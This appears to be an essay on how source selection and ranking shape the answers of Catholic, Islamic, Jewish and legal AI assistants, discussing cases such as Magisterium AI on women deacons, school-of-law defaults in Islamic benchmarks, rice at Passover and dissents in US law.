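Magisterium AI had 3,600 documents in September 2023, 26,323 by 28 April 2025 and, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*, more than 32,000 by 2026. Between the first two dates it added an average of about 37 a day. A theologian grading each of those by hand, eight hours a day with no days off, would have had about thirteen minutes per document. Labelling a whole series at once makes the task possible, but nobody can have spent long assessing most of these texts individually.

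Over 11% of the comments that Ang analysed (roughly 40) concerned the database, more than any other subject. In over 6% (roughly 20), users said that official documents alone could not answer questions on matters such as scripture, liturgy and Church history. In over 4% (roughly 15), they wanted the system to get better at distinguishing important documents from minor ones. These numbers are small, and the comments come from users who chose to write in.

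One user wanted a much narrower library, limited to official teaching by popes, councils and the Vatican departments with authority to teach. The rule would exclude papal interviews on aeroplanes and statements from bodies such as the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations. It is clear and would be easy to apply.

Ang rejects it on both counts. On interviews, Ang argues that the grade of a teaching depends on its content and the pope's intention, not its setting. A pope could in principle define an infallible doctrine at a press conference on a plane, however unwise that might be. Ang also cites a 2014 interview in which Francis described his constant statements and homilies as "magisterium". This is a good case against a blanket ban, but the curator must still judge each remark separately, and most papal small talk is plainly not doctrine. In Ang's own first test, excluding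 informal papal remarks would have kept the Singapore comment out of the library, and a user who asked about other religions would have seen no tension.

Magisterium AI includes scholarly works and the writings of saints as well as official Church documents. Ang thinks it should, because the official documents do not address many questions, and says of adding more philosophy, theology and history, "The more, the better." When Ang asked why the Holy Spirit had to come after Jesus's Ascension, the assistant cited several official texts and produced seven vague paragraphs. Catholic Answers, a website that explains Catholic belief, dealt with the same question in two paragraphs, using a passage from the Letter to the Hebrews.

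Adding more theologians, as that advice recommends, makes the answers richer but also makes them depend more on the system's ability to tell a theologian's opinion from official teaching.

Some users asked for a way to choose the sources themselves. They can sometimes do this by naming a document in the prompt. When Ang asked what one letter by John Paul II taught about the conjugal act, the reply drew only on that letter. Excluding a document did not work when Ang asked about the nature of blessings and told Magisterium AI to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 declaration permitting priests to give informal blessings to same-sex couples. The system cited the declaration anyway, both in its normal mode and in a slower "Reasoning Mode". The Icelandic team similarly found, with trusted websites, that an instruction in a prompt does not restrict sources as reliably as a filter.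 Without a filter, a scholar cannot use the assistant to reconstruct what the Church taught about blessings before 2023, and a critic of the declaration cannot see how much of the answer depends on it.

### Recency, authority and form

Ang proposes three priorities for ranking documents. The priority of recency puts newer texts ahead of older ones, so the 1983 Code of Canon Law displaces the 1917 Code. The priority of authority favours weightier sources whatever their date, so Aquinas should often come before lesser theologians who wrote after him. Under the priority of form, the assistant should not repeat old phrasing as though it were current, because a truth can outlast the language used to express it.

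The priorities conflict. The Church's official Latin Bible dates from 1979, but scholars may have good reasons to prefer the 1592 edition for some purposes. An unnamed academic had earlier complained that the library would favour modern documents anyway, because it did not yet include many older Latin works. If so, ranking newer texts higher would add to a bias that digitisation had already created.

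In July 2023, soon after Magisterium AI launched, a user asked it why women cannot become priests. It cited Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, which gives as the reason that a woman is in a "state of subjection". The passage comes from a supplement that Aquinas's disciples compiled. A retriever would be likely to select it because it carries a famous name and addresses almost exactly the user's question, but it is not how the Church now explains the rule. By May 2025, Longbeard had corrected the problem, and the assistant answered from the Catechism and *Ordinatio Sacerdotalis*, John Paul II's 1994 letter reserving the priesthood to men.

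The new answer is better for someone who wants to know what the Church teaches today, but Ang does not report how Longbeard made the change. If the developers only lowered the passage's rank for that question, a historian can still find it. If they removed it, the assistant no longer has that evidence of how medieval theologians defended the rule, and a reader might conclude that the modern reasons were always the main ones.

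Even someone who knows the tradition well can classify a text's authority in a disputable way. Ang uses a 2007 document on infants who die unbaptised as an example of recent official teaching that should outweigh the older theory of limbo. But the document came from the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican's doctrinal office and has no teaching authority of its own. A curator who followed Ang's label would be favouring one theological opinion over another because it came from a Vatican body.

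Ang leaves the developers to decide how to combine the three priorities. A ranking program needs a numerical rule for weighing them against each other, such as how many centuries' difference in age one step in authority outweighs, and the Church has never published one.

### The answer on women deacons

Deacons are the lowest of the three ranks of ordained clergy, below priests and bishops. They can baptise, preach and conduct weddings, and the Church currently ordains only men. Phyllis Zagano (2025) described asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons in *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a Religion News Service column that the National Catholic Reporter reprinted on 20 November 2025. Zagano is a party to the dispute over women deacons, and Hunter (2026), in *What's barring women from being deacons again?*, presents her as a scholar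 who considers restoring them theologically correct.

Zagano's main complaint was that the assistant presented opinion as fact. It cited two recent articles from what she calls a conservative academic journal and stated that deacons represent Christ as head of the Church in the same way as priests and bishops. If deacons share this role with priests, the arguments against women priests may also apply to women deacons. Zagano replies that the Church describes deacons as acting in the person of Christ the servant. The assistant also stated that the Church had never sacramentally ordained a woman as a deacon, which historians dispute, and concluded that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons".

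Two weeks after the reprint, the Vatican published the findings of a commission on women deacons led by Cardinal Giuseppe Petrocchi. USCCB's *Papal commission votes against ordaining women deacons* reports that in July 2022 its members had voted seven to one for a statement that the state of research "rules out" moving towards admitting women to the diaconate as a degree of holy orders. The statement added that this assessment did not yet allow a "definitive judgment" like the one on women priests. According to PBS's *Vatican commission again votes against ordaining women as deacons*, Petrocchi found two schools of theology, one open to women deacons and one opposed, that could not currently be reconciled. The Daily Compass' *The diaconate divides Vatican commission on women deacons* (2025) notes that the pope is free to disregard the commission's opinion.

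The commission's statement partly supports each side. Magisterium AI was right about which way the Vatican leaned but wrong about the grade of authority. "Definitively" is a technical term in this tradition, and using it placed a disputed judgement in the first or second row of the table when it belonged in the third at best. Zagano was right that nobody with the authority to close the question had done so, but her account of an open discussion, written before the report came out, would now be incomplete without the commission's negative vote.

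Pope Leo XIV ordered the release of Petrocchi's findings. Newsday suggested this could mean he considered the issue closed, but also described him as seemingly noncommittal. INFOVATICANA's *La asamblea sinodal irlandesa pide seguir explorando el diaconado femenino* (2026) reported that 54% of delegates to an Irish Church assembly in October 2026 supported exploring the question of women deacons further. That month, Sister Mary Barron, a newly appointed Vatican official, also renewed her support for women deacons. In late November, Zagano's *Pope Leo condemns machismo, but stays silent on women deacons* (2026) noted that the pope had still said nothing on the matter.

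Catholics also disagree about whether the ordination of women as deacons is still open to discussion. The Catholic Herald's *Irish synod assembly calls for Church to move forward with female deacons* (2026) describes it as a question that "refuses to be silenced" despite a wide range of Church teaching against it. A curator who labels the question either open or closed therefore takes a side. The safest answer would say only that the Church does not ordain women as deacons, that a commission has advised against changing this but has not called its advice final, and that the pope has not ruled.

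Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Zagano's test since the commission's report, so it is unclear whether Magisterium AI now answers this way. Longbeard fixed the answer about women priests, so it may have corrected this one too.

The cause of the original error is also uncertain. Zagano suspected that the programmers and their software favored some documents and ignored others. But a missing text does not fully explain the error, because the assistant mentioned the final document of the 2024 synod, the meeting of bishops that called for the question to stay open. It misread that document as concerning only "non-ordained" ministries. The two journal articles may have outranked everything else because they addressed the question directly, and the model may then have interpreted the synod's text in light of them. By Zagano's account, the same assistant gave sound answers about homosexuality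 and COVID-19 vaccines, which is some evidence against a general slant. Removing the two articles and asking the question again would show how much they mattered, but only Longbeard can run that test.

### The builders' reply and their plans

Sanders has long conceded that the answers are imperfect and that the product cannot replace the Church's authorities. He replies to critics who fear that religious AI imitates spiritual authority that a user is no more seeking communion with software than a scholar is with a card catalogue. Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports this argument and describes the tool as a synthesiser of the Church's collective memory. The comparison addresses the worry about imitation fairly well, but not Zagano's complaint, because a card catalogue lists the article in favour of women deacons next to the article against and leaves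 the reader to do the synthesis that this tool does itself.

Sanders came close to the critics' view in a November 2026 interview, telling Shiner (2026) that "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say." The interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, appeared in Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for many years. Sanders was warning against running the Church's teaching on systems it does not control. The warning also applies to Longbeard, a private company whose assistant runs on models from Google and OpenAI, according to Forbes.

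Sanders wants the Vatican to help establish a benchmark for how faithful AI models are to Church teaching. The natural choice for this work would be the AI commission that Pope Leo approved in May 2026, which brings together seven Vatican bodies, including the doctrinal office. Its president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, doubts that technologies are neutral. He told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, that they are "products marked by those who develop them".

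An official benchmark could help if it scored both an answer's content and the grade of authority the answer gives that content. It would then have caught the word "definitively". A test with one right answer per question would have no accurate answer to list for women deacons, and might push assistants towards false certainty on the questions that the Church has left unsettled.

Two brothers, Peter and Thomas Cooney, began building Acutis AI, a competitor to Magisterium AI, over the Christmas break in 2025, while Peter was an economics student. It had about 5,000 users by July 2026. The brothers assembled its library from the Catechism, papal encyclicals, the works of Aquinas and other Church documents, according to Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future*. The library also includes an author whose wording caused trouble for Magisterium AI in 2023. Noreen Herzfeld, an expert interviewed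 in Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley bishop, two Catholic AI experts weigh in on AI evangelization* (2024), expected Catholic bots to give competing answers where the Church is divided, such as on the role of women. Competing answers would alert a user who consulted both assistants to the disagreement, but most people probably consult only one.

Longbeard plans to release Ephrem, its own Catholic language model, in 2027. Sanders began developing it after Magisterium AI's users moved from research questions to personal and moral ones within three weeks of that product's launch. Ephrem is supposed to find Church teachings and saints relevant to a person's situation and suggest readings, prayers or habits. Someone asking whether to forgive a brother or leave a marriage is less likely than a seminarian to check which grade of teaching the advice is based on. The advice may also become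 harder to check, because if Longbeard trains Ephrem on its library, two journal articles could shape what it tells people about deacons without being cited.

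## Islamic and Jewish assistants: traditions that keep several valid rulings

Sunni Islam and Judaism have no office that can end a dispute by ruling on it, as a pope can for Catholics, and both have accepted some of their disagreements for more than a thousand years. Looking for the highest-ranking text helps an assistant less than it does with Catholic documents, because on many questions several texts of equal rank give different answers, and the one that applies depends on who is asking.

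### The schools of law and one prayer

Islamic law, or fiqh, is what jurists have worked out from the Quran and hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, usually the one that is most common where their family comes from. Each school accepts the other three as valid. Shia Muslims use different hadith collections and have their own schools, mainly the Twelver (or Ja'fari), the Zaydi and the Ismaili. The Arabic word for recognised disagreement among jurists is *ikhtilaf*.

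Jurists can disagree while accepting the same evidence. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, gives the example of funeral prayers for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once held such a prayer for the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik, founders of two of the schools, took this as a privilege of the Prophet that other Muslims should not copy. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, founders of the other two, approved the practice because they held that calling it a privilege needs proof.

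The schools also differ on whether a man must perform the five daily prayers with others, a question jurists have long asked. The Hanbali, Shafi'i and Maliki classifications below come from an example in *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a large test by Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues of what language models know about Islam.

| School | How it classes congregational prayer | A man who prays alone at home |
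|---|---|---|
| Hanbali | Individual obligation | Neglects a duty, unless he has an excuse |
| Shafi'i | Communal obligation | Does no wrong if enough others pray together |
| Maliki | Recommended | Loses merit but neglects no duty |
| Hanafi | Emphasised practice of the Prophet, or "necessary", depending on the jurist | Deserves blame if he makes a habit of it |
| Twelver Shia | Recommended | Loses merit but neglects no duty |

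An assistant whose corpus contained only Hanbali books would tell a Maliki that he was neglecting a duty. It could quote its sources accurately and still be wrong about what his school requires.

Legal terms can also differ in meaning between schools. Atif and colleagues point out that *wajib* has a specific meaning in Hanafi law, while in the other schools it means the same as *fard*, "obligatory". Hanafi jurists place it one grade lower. A passage separated from its heading may not show which grade the author meant.

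### Which school a model chooses when nobody names one

Eight hundred of the 10,013 questions in IslamicMMLU have no wrong answer. Each of these has four options, one for each Sunni school, without naming the schools, and the model must reply with a single letter. One question is whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid in the Hanafi option and invalid or void in the other three, which differ slightly in wording. Abdelaal and colleagues put the questions to 26 models in Arabic and counted how often each model chose each school's option.

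A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time, or 200 times in 800. The team measured departures from this with a chi-squared test. For each school, it takes the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it and divides by E, then adds up the four results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

A perfectly even model scores zero, and an unbiased one would exceed 7.8 by chance about one time in twenty. Among 26 unbiased models, one or two would probably do so. The team therefore divided the permitted error rate of 5% by 26, which raises the threshold to about 14.9.

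Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly between the schools, with a score of 0.32. GPT-5.1 leaned towards the Hanbali school (chosen 35.6% of the time), and models specialised in Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi school (32% to 33%). According to Abdelaal and colleagues, only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the stricter threshold, with a score of 16.06.

That claim does not fit the other figures. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 285 times, 85 more than expected, which adds 85²/200, or 36.1, to its score. The other three schools share the remaining 515 choices, and even the most equal split adds another 12.0. GPT-5.1 must therefore score at least 48, more than three times the stricter line. By the same calculation, a model that chose the Hanafi option 32% of the time scores at least 20.9. The team may have used percentages instead of counts, as if each model had answered 100 questions, which would make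 every published score eight times too small. If so, Gemini 3 Flash's corrected score would be about 2.6, which still counts as even, but more models would lean towards one school than the paper concludes.

The reason for the leanings is unknown. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models reflect training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali and the Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

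An even score is also an odd target. A model that picked letters at random would achieve one, and a Maliki who relied on it would get another school's option about three times in four. The guardian question raises a further problem, because a model that treated the marriage as invalid would never choose the Hanafi option, and its choice among the other three might depend only on phrasing. The test does show that many models have a default school, which matters because a user who doesn't name a school may get that default without being told. It cannot show how often a model would mention the other schools if it could write a full answer.

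### The tests have curators too

All 4,000 law questions in IslamicMMLU come from one book, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, which Al-Azhar University in Cairo commissioned. The book is respected, and its layout suits a test with four options. But it covers only the four Sunni schools, so the test includes no Shia rulings. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one encyclopedia also limits coverage of minority opinions within each school, regional variation and new reasoning by living jurists.

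Software then made a second selection. Three OpenAI models extracted rulings from the book's 2,221 pages, with disagreements resolved by majority vote. A fourth model checked the results against the text, which left 2,163 rulings on 797 topics. GPT-5.1, one of the three extractors, also drafted the questions and was later tested on them. A professor at Al-Azhar reviewed 213 questions and approved 207. Two of the three outright rejections were for attributing a ruling to the wrong school, an error that was rare but matters in a test about schools.

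Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,465 questions for *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, drawing on 35 works of classical and modern Islamic scholarship. The law questions come from six books, all by Shafi'i jurists, though only one title names the school. The researchers acknowledge that these questions do not cover every school, but a developer who sees only a "jurisprudence" score would not guess that it measures knowledge of mainly one. Unless a question specifies the school, a model could lose marks for a correct Hanafi ruling.

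*IslamicLegalBench* (2026), by Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, covers the widest range of schools, drawing on 38 texts from seven. Ten texts are Hanafi, eight Maliki, six Hanbali, five Shafi'i, four Twelver, three Zaydi and two Zahiri (a small school known for reading texts literally). Elmahjub and colleagues explain that these numbers do not measure any school's importance. The numbers partly reflect which books exist in machine-readable form, though the team guaranteed every school a minimum.

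They also left out books that circulate widely online, since a model may already have seen them in training, unless they needed those books to compare schools. That rule makes sense for an exam but would be a strange way to choose an assistant's sources. Labelling the schools proved difficult even for specialists. One of their tables describes the seven schools as four Sunni and three Shia, which wrongly counts the Zahiris, who arose within Sunni Islam, as Shia.

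### How well models know each school

Naming a school in the question should remove the problem of defaults, if the model knows that school's law. Atif and colleagues tested this with 120 questions, mostly about worship, asking each one once for every Sunni school in both English and Arabic. They took the rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia and used GPT-4o to grade the answers, after checking a sample of its grades against human judgments. These are the shares of fully correct answers in English for the three best models.

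| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o does best on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is available online. They write that Gemini shows no such disparity, but its scores in their own figures follow nearly the same pattern. Another explanation is that the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. If more errors remained in the reference answers for the other schools, models would look worse on those schools than they are. The results for Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, are some evidence against this, because it did best on Shafi'i law when tested against the same answers.

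In Arabic, the gaps between schools mostly shrank, but scores also fell. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers 28% of the time, compared with 46% in English, even though the encyclopedia and the original questions were in Arabic.

The team also told models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, warning that they would otherwise "go to jail". In English, GPT-4o never said this and got about 45% of the questions wrong. Gemini declined to answer 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. There were only 48 questions in each language, so the contrast matters more than the exact rates. Since the same instruction made Gemini very cautious in Arabic but much less so in English, a builder would need to test it in every language the assistant offers.

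These models are now old, and the differences between schools have narrowed. On IslamicMMLU's multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87% and 92% for each of the four schools, and GPT-5 between 82% and 84%. But choosing from four options is easier than writing a ruling unaided, and Abdelaal and colleagues still found models giving one school's ruling when the question named another.

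Open questions about exact wording remained harder. In IslamicLegalBench, GPT-5 scored highest of nine models, with 67.65% of its answers correct, and Elmahjub and colleagues judged that 21.25% contained invented or false content. They also planted errors in some questions, such as describing a well-known Hanafi work as Maliki. Six of the nine models accepted such errors more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. An assistant may therefore confirm a user's mistake about which school a book belongs to.

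The test is a weak measure of how well models compare positions, because only five of its 718 questions fall into the category for comparing schools. The sample question contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, which shows that scholars disagree within schools as well as between them.

### How often the answer is disputed

*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of how often the schools disagree about finance. Its test of 2,000 items was drawn from fatwas, which are scholars' answers to particular questions, collected from 13 websites. About 74% of the items concerned points on which the schools agree, such as the ban on lending at interest, so an assistant would not have to hedge every answer. In 289 cases, or 14.4%, the disagreement was serious enough to change the ruling, for example from permitted to forbidden.

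Disputes affected 8% of questions about interest, 22% of those about zakat (the yearly duty to give alms) and 26% of those about Islamic insurance, though only 38 questions were about insurance. Zakat accounted for 173 of the 289 disputed questions. A classic example is gold jewellery that a woman owns and wears. Hanafi jurists say she owes 2.5% of its value each year, or the value of five grams on 200 grams of gold. The standard view in the other three schools is that she owes nothing.

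The real rate of dispute may be higher than 14.4%, because Elbadry and colleagues counted only cases where the reference answer mentioned the disagreement. Their count misses disputes where the scholar stated one school's view and left out the others. Eight of the 13 websites are Saudi, and a collection of Turkish or Moroccan fatwas might yield a different figure.

Their treatment of disputed questions is sensible. The reference answers set out the valid alternatives, and the grading rules for written answers accept any legitimate ruling, so a model does not lose marks for following a different school. However, a model can also earn full marks by giving one ruling without indicating that others exist, so a high score does not show that its answers are faithful to the tradition.

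### Letting the user choose a school

Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot has one of the strictest rules of any deployed assistant about which texts it can use. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, it answers only from fatwas that have already been verified, and passes the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. Such a collection can offer a choice between schools of law only if the people who verified the fatwas included rulings from several schools, so a Maliki pilgrim visiting Mecca would need to know whether they did.

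Fanar-Sadiq, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, adds a retrieval system for Islamic texts. In IslamicMMLU it scored 94.4% on the Quran, against 56.9% for the standard Fanar model. On law the difference was much smaller, 77.4% against 74.5%. The comparison is rough because the two systems may differ in more than retrieval. The pattern is plausible, though, since a verse is in one known place, while a ruling can depend on several passages and on knowing which school each belongs to. Fanar-Sadiq is also one of the Arabic-specialised models, which as a group leaned towards Hanafi answers when no school was named.

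A user can type "according to the Maliki school" into a chatbot, but this is unreliable because models sometimes mix up the schools. Magisterium AI's handling of a document it was told to ignore also suggests that an instruction cannot replace a filter. A dependable setting would label every passage with its school and let the retriever search only the matching ones. The labeling would be laborious, since encyclopedias like al-Jaziri's discuss all four schools under one topic. Someone would have to divide each entry by school before the software cut it into passages, and decide what to do with sentences that apply to all of them.

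When the user has not named a school, the assistant could list every valid ruling. The usual objection is that this encourages "fatwa shopping", in which people collect opinions and follow the easiest. Asking which school the user follows avoids this and gives a shorter answer, but it does not help recent converts or the many Muslims who have never thought about the matter. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Malaysian scholars recommend that an assistant either state which tradition it is answering from or present answers from several sources. Either would be better than defaulting to one tradition without telling the user.

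There is limited evidence about what ordinary chatbots do now. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put questions to chatbots of their own choosing. When asked for different opinions on whether Islam allows music, the chatbots gave some answers that forbade it, some that allowed it with conditions, and some that allowed it on spiritual grounds associated with Sufism, the mystical tradition in Islam. DeepSeek tended to forbid music and sounded more certain, while ChatGPT and Gemini more often allowed it with conditions. This comparison of brands is weak evidence, because the study had little control over which tools people used or how they used them, and it analysed only five of its ten sets of questions.

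It also observes, more usefully, that the chatbots commonly reported mixed scholarly views without naming the scholars who held them. Readers told that "some scholars permit it" learn that a disagreement exists, but not whether those scholars belong to the readers' own school.

### Why the Mishnah records opinions that lost

Jewish law usually settles on a ruling, but its oldest code, the Mishnah, also preserves rejected views. Compiled in about 200 CE, the Mishnah often gives one rabbi's view and then the majority's, which is normally the law. Its tractate Eduyot ("Testimonies") explains why an individual's view should be recorded even when the majority rejected it.

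Eduyot 1:5 explains that an individual's dissenting view is recorded because a later court may come to prefer it and will then have an authority to rely on. It adds that one court cannot overturn another's decision unless it is greater in both wisdom and number. In Eduyot 1:6, Rabbi Judah gives an opposing reason. If someone insists on a practice because "I have received this tradition", the record lets others reply that what this person heard was the rejected opinion.

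Both purposes fail if a curator keeps only the rulings in force. A rabbi researching a hard case would not find the earlier authority. A woman who asked about something her grandfather used to do might be told that no such view existed, even though the Mishnah names the rabbi who held it. Including the rejected opinions without labels would be no better, because Rabbi Judah's reply only works if readers can see which opinion was rejected.

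In the Babylonian Talmud, a commentary on the Mishnah, a heavenly voice settles a long dispute between two groups of scholars, the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai (Eruvin 13b). It declares that "these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the House of Hillel. The Talmud explains that Hillel's followers earned this partly by teaching their opponents' view alongside their own, and stating it first. An assistant that gives only the House of Hillel's ruling would state the law correctly but leave out the opposing view, which Hillel's own followers taught.

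### Rice at Passover

Some disagreements in Jewish law never produced a single ruling, because different communities kept different customs. During the festival of Passover, Jews may not eat leavened grain. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, printed in Venice in 1565, is the most influential code of Jewish law. It largely follows the authorities of the Sephardic Jews, whose roots are in Spain and Portugal. In the section on daily life and festivals (Orach Chayim 453:1), Karo writes that rice and legumes do not become leaven and that one may cook them at Passover.

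Moses Isserles, a rabbi in Kraków, soon wrote glosses that added the customs of the Ashkenazi Jews of central and eastern Europe. Here he notes that some authorities forbid these foods, and that the Ashkenazi custom is to be strict and one should not depart from it. But he permits a dish if any of them fell into it by accident, and he allows people to keep legumes in the house.

Suppose a user asks, "May Jews eat rice at Passover?" The answer depends on which of these texts the curator loaded.

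| What the corpus holds | An answer faithful to it | Whom it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Karo alone | Yes | Ashkenazi Jews who keep the custom |
| Isserles's gloss alone | No, custom forbids it | Most Sephardic Jews |
| Karo with Isserles | Karo permits it, but Ashkenazi custom forbids it | Far fewer people |

The first answer is faithful to its corpus, and its citation would pass a check, but it presents the Sephardic rule as the rule for all Jews.

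The third answer is much better but incomplete. Some Sephardic and North African families also avoid rice. A library that ends in the sixteenth century also lacks later decisions. In 2015, for example, the law committee of the Conservative movement, a large non-Orthodox denomination based in the United States, permitted Ashkenazi Jews to eat rice and legumes at Passover. Orthodox authorities do not accept that decision.

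Even when a curator loads both authors, the assistant may fail to retrieve one of them. Printed editions set Isserles's glosses inside Karo's paragraphs, and this gloss opens with "And some forbid", without naming rice or Passover. If the software starts a new passage there, a search for rice at Passover may miss the objection, just as a search for cremation could miss the invented church's minority report. The remedy is to keep each gloss in the same passage as the sentence it comments on, which a general-purpose text splitter will not do unless configured to.

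Virtual Havruta is a prototype study companion named after the traditional practice of learning in pairs. It retrieves passages from Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts. Sefaria's Hebrew text of the *Shulchan Aruch* includes Isserles's glosses, so the Ashkenazi rule is at least available.

Adding the Talmud to the corpus brings in an older opinion that is easy to confuse with the Ashkenazi custom of avoiding rice at Passover. In tractate Pesachim (35a), Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri holds that rice is a true grain and can become leaven, so eating leavened rice at Passover would be a grave offence. Other rabbis rejected this view. The Ashkenazi custom arose in the Middle Ages as a precaution, and those who keep it generally agree that rice is not leaven. If asked why an Ashkenazi family avoids rice, an assistant that has the Talmud but not Isserles might well give Rabbi Yochanan ben Nuri's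 opinion as the reason. It would be quoting the Talmud accurately but attributing to the family a view that the family's own rabbis rejected.

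## Law: unpublished decisions, dissents and overruled cases

Rabbis and Muslim jurists can leave two rulings standing, but a judge has to decide each case for one side. In common-law countries such as the United States, that decision may bind other judges. American courts also rank their own decisions, often one by one, and sometimes discard them, which gives curators of legal texts a good deal of official guidance. But the ranking is based on which decisions judges must follow, and lawyers read decisions for other reasons too.

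### Which decisions a judge must follow

Binding authority is a decision that a judge must follow, and persuasive authority is one that a judge may follow if the reasoning seems good. Whether a decision is binding depends on the rank of the court that issued it and on that court's jurisdiction, the territory and subjects over which it has power. In the US federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals review their rulings, and the Supreme Court can review the courts of appeals. Twelve of the thirteen each cover a region called a circuit. A Sixth Circuit ruling binds federal trial judges in Ohio but is only persuasive in California. The states have their own courts, which make the final decisions on state law.

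The Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*. The regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year, so most disagreements between them never reach the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* tracks these "circuit splits", which leave people in similar situations with different rights under the same federal law. An assistant that doesn't know where its user lives may not know which rule applies, much like one that doesn't know which school of Islamic law its user follows.

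Several judges usually hear an appeal. The majority's opinion contains the holding, the point of law that decides the case. A judge who disagrees may write a dissent, which is not binding. When a court overrules an earlier decision, it declares that judges should no longer follow it, but the text stays in the law reports.

### Decisions that set no precedent

U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* counts decisions by the twelve regional courts of appeals. In the year to September 2025, 85.9% of them were unpublished, with shares ranging from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth. "Unpublished" means that the court does not intend the decision as precedent, usually because the judges think it applies settled law to ordinary facts. Anyone can still read most of these decisions online.

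Of the 20,885 unpublished decisions, 19,728 explained the judges' reasons. Under Rule 32.1 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, federal courts cannot forbid anyone to cite unpublished federal decisions issued since the start of 2007, though each court decides how much weight to give them. State rules vary. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin's *State v. Moche Lamar Greer* (2025) begins with a notice that opinions of its type "may not be cited in any court of this state as precedent". An assistant that quoted the case accurately but left out the notice could lead someone without a lawyer to break the rule.

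A curator who admits only published opinions leaves out about six of every seven federal appeal decisions and most of the evidence of how judges treat routine cases. If the curator admits everything, the retriever may return no precedential decisions. If it drew ten of the year's decisions at random, there would be a 22% chance of this. The real chance is probably lower, because published opinions tend to be longer, but the retriever still needs labels to distinguish published from unpublished decisions.

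Trial-court rulings rank lower still. They bind the parties to the case but not other judges, and a jury's verdict comes with no reasons. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal assistants in spring 2024. One question was what an employee in the Eleventh Circuit must prove in a claim of retaliation for taking medical leave. Lexis+ AI, from the publisher LexisNexis, replied that the circuit had not definitively ruled, citing a recent appeal decision on one side and two trial-court rulings on the other. But the appeal decision was controlling, and the trial-court rulings were older. The assistant's broad library had made a settled question look open, the opposite of what Magisterium AI did with the question of women deacons.

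When a case settles, there is no judgment to add to an assistant's library. Suppose 100 workers sue a company, which privately settles with the 60 who have the strongest claims and fights the other 40 in court, winning 30 of those cases. A complete library of the court's decisions would show the company winning three cases out of four, although 70 of the 100 workers got money. Better labels or a better retriever can't correct this, because the settlements were never public. An assistant can explain what courts have held, but its library is a poor basis for telling a worker how such claims usually end.

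### A dissent that became law

In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, that the Constitution let states punish consensual gay sex even in a private home. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. According to the summary reproduced by LSU Law Center, he concluded that a majority's traditional view that a practice is immoral is not enough reason to ban it, and that the Constitution protects people's decisions about physical intimacy as a form of liberty.

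Texas later convicted two men under a similar law and fined them $200 each. A state appeal court upheld the convictions and treated *Bowers* as controlling, according to a summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). In *Lawrence*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision and overruled *Bowers*. The majority wrote, as quoted by ABA Journal, that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling in Bowers and should control here".

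Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the federal Constitution allows a state to make gay sex a crime. These are the answers the assistant might give with each of three different libraries, both today and in 2002, had it existed then.

| What the library holds | Answer in 2002 | Answer today |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinions only | Yes, under *Bowers* | No, under *Lawrence* |
| Dissents as well, labelled | Yes, under *Bowers*, though four justices disagreed and Stevens argued that the Constitution protects such choices | No, under *Lawrence*, which adopted the reasoning of Stevens's 1986 dissent |
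| Dissents as well, unlabelled | Possibly "no" or "unsettled", with *Bowers* as the citation | Probably no, but perhaps with a passage from a *Lawrence* dissent presented as the law |

In 2002, the short answer from the first library would have helped a man who wanted to know whether he could be arrested, but it would have been much less useful to the two Texans' lawyers, who needed the best available argument that *Bowers* was wrong. The Mishnah preserves rejected opinions partly so that a later court can rely on them.

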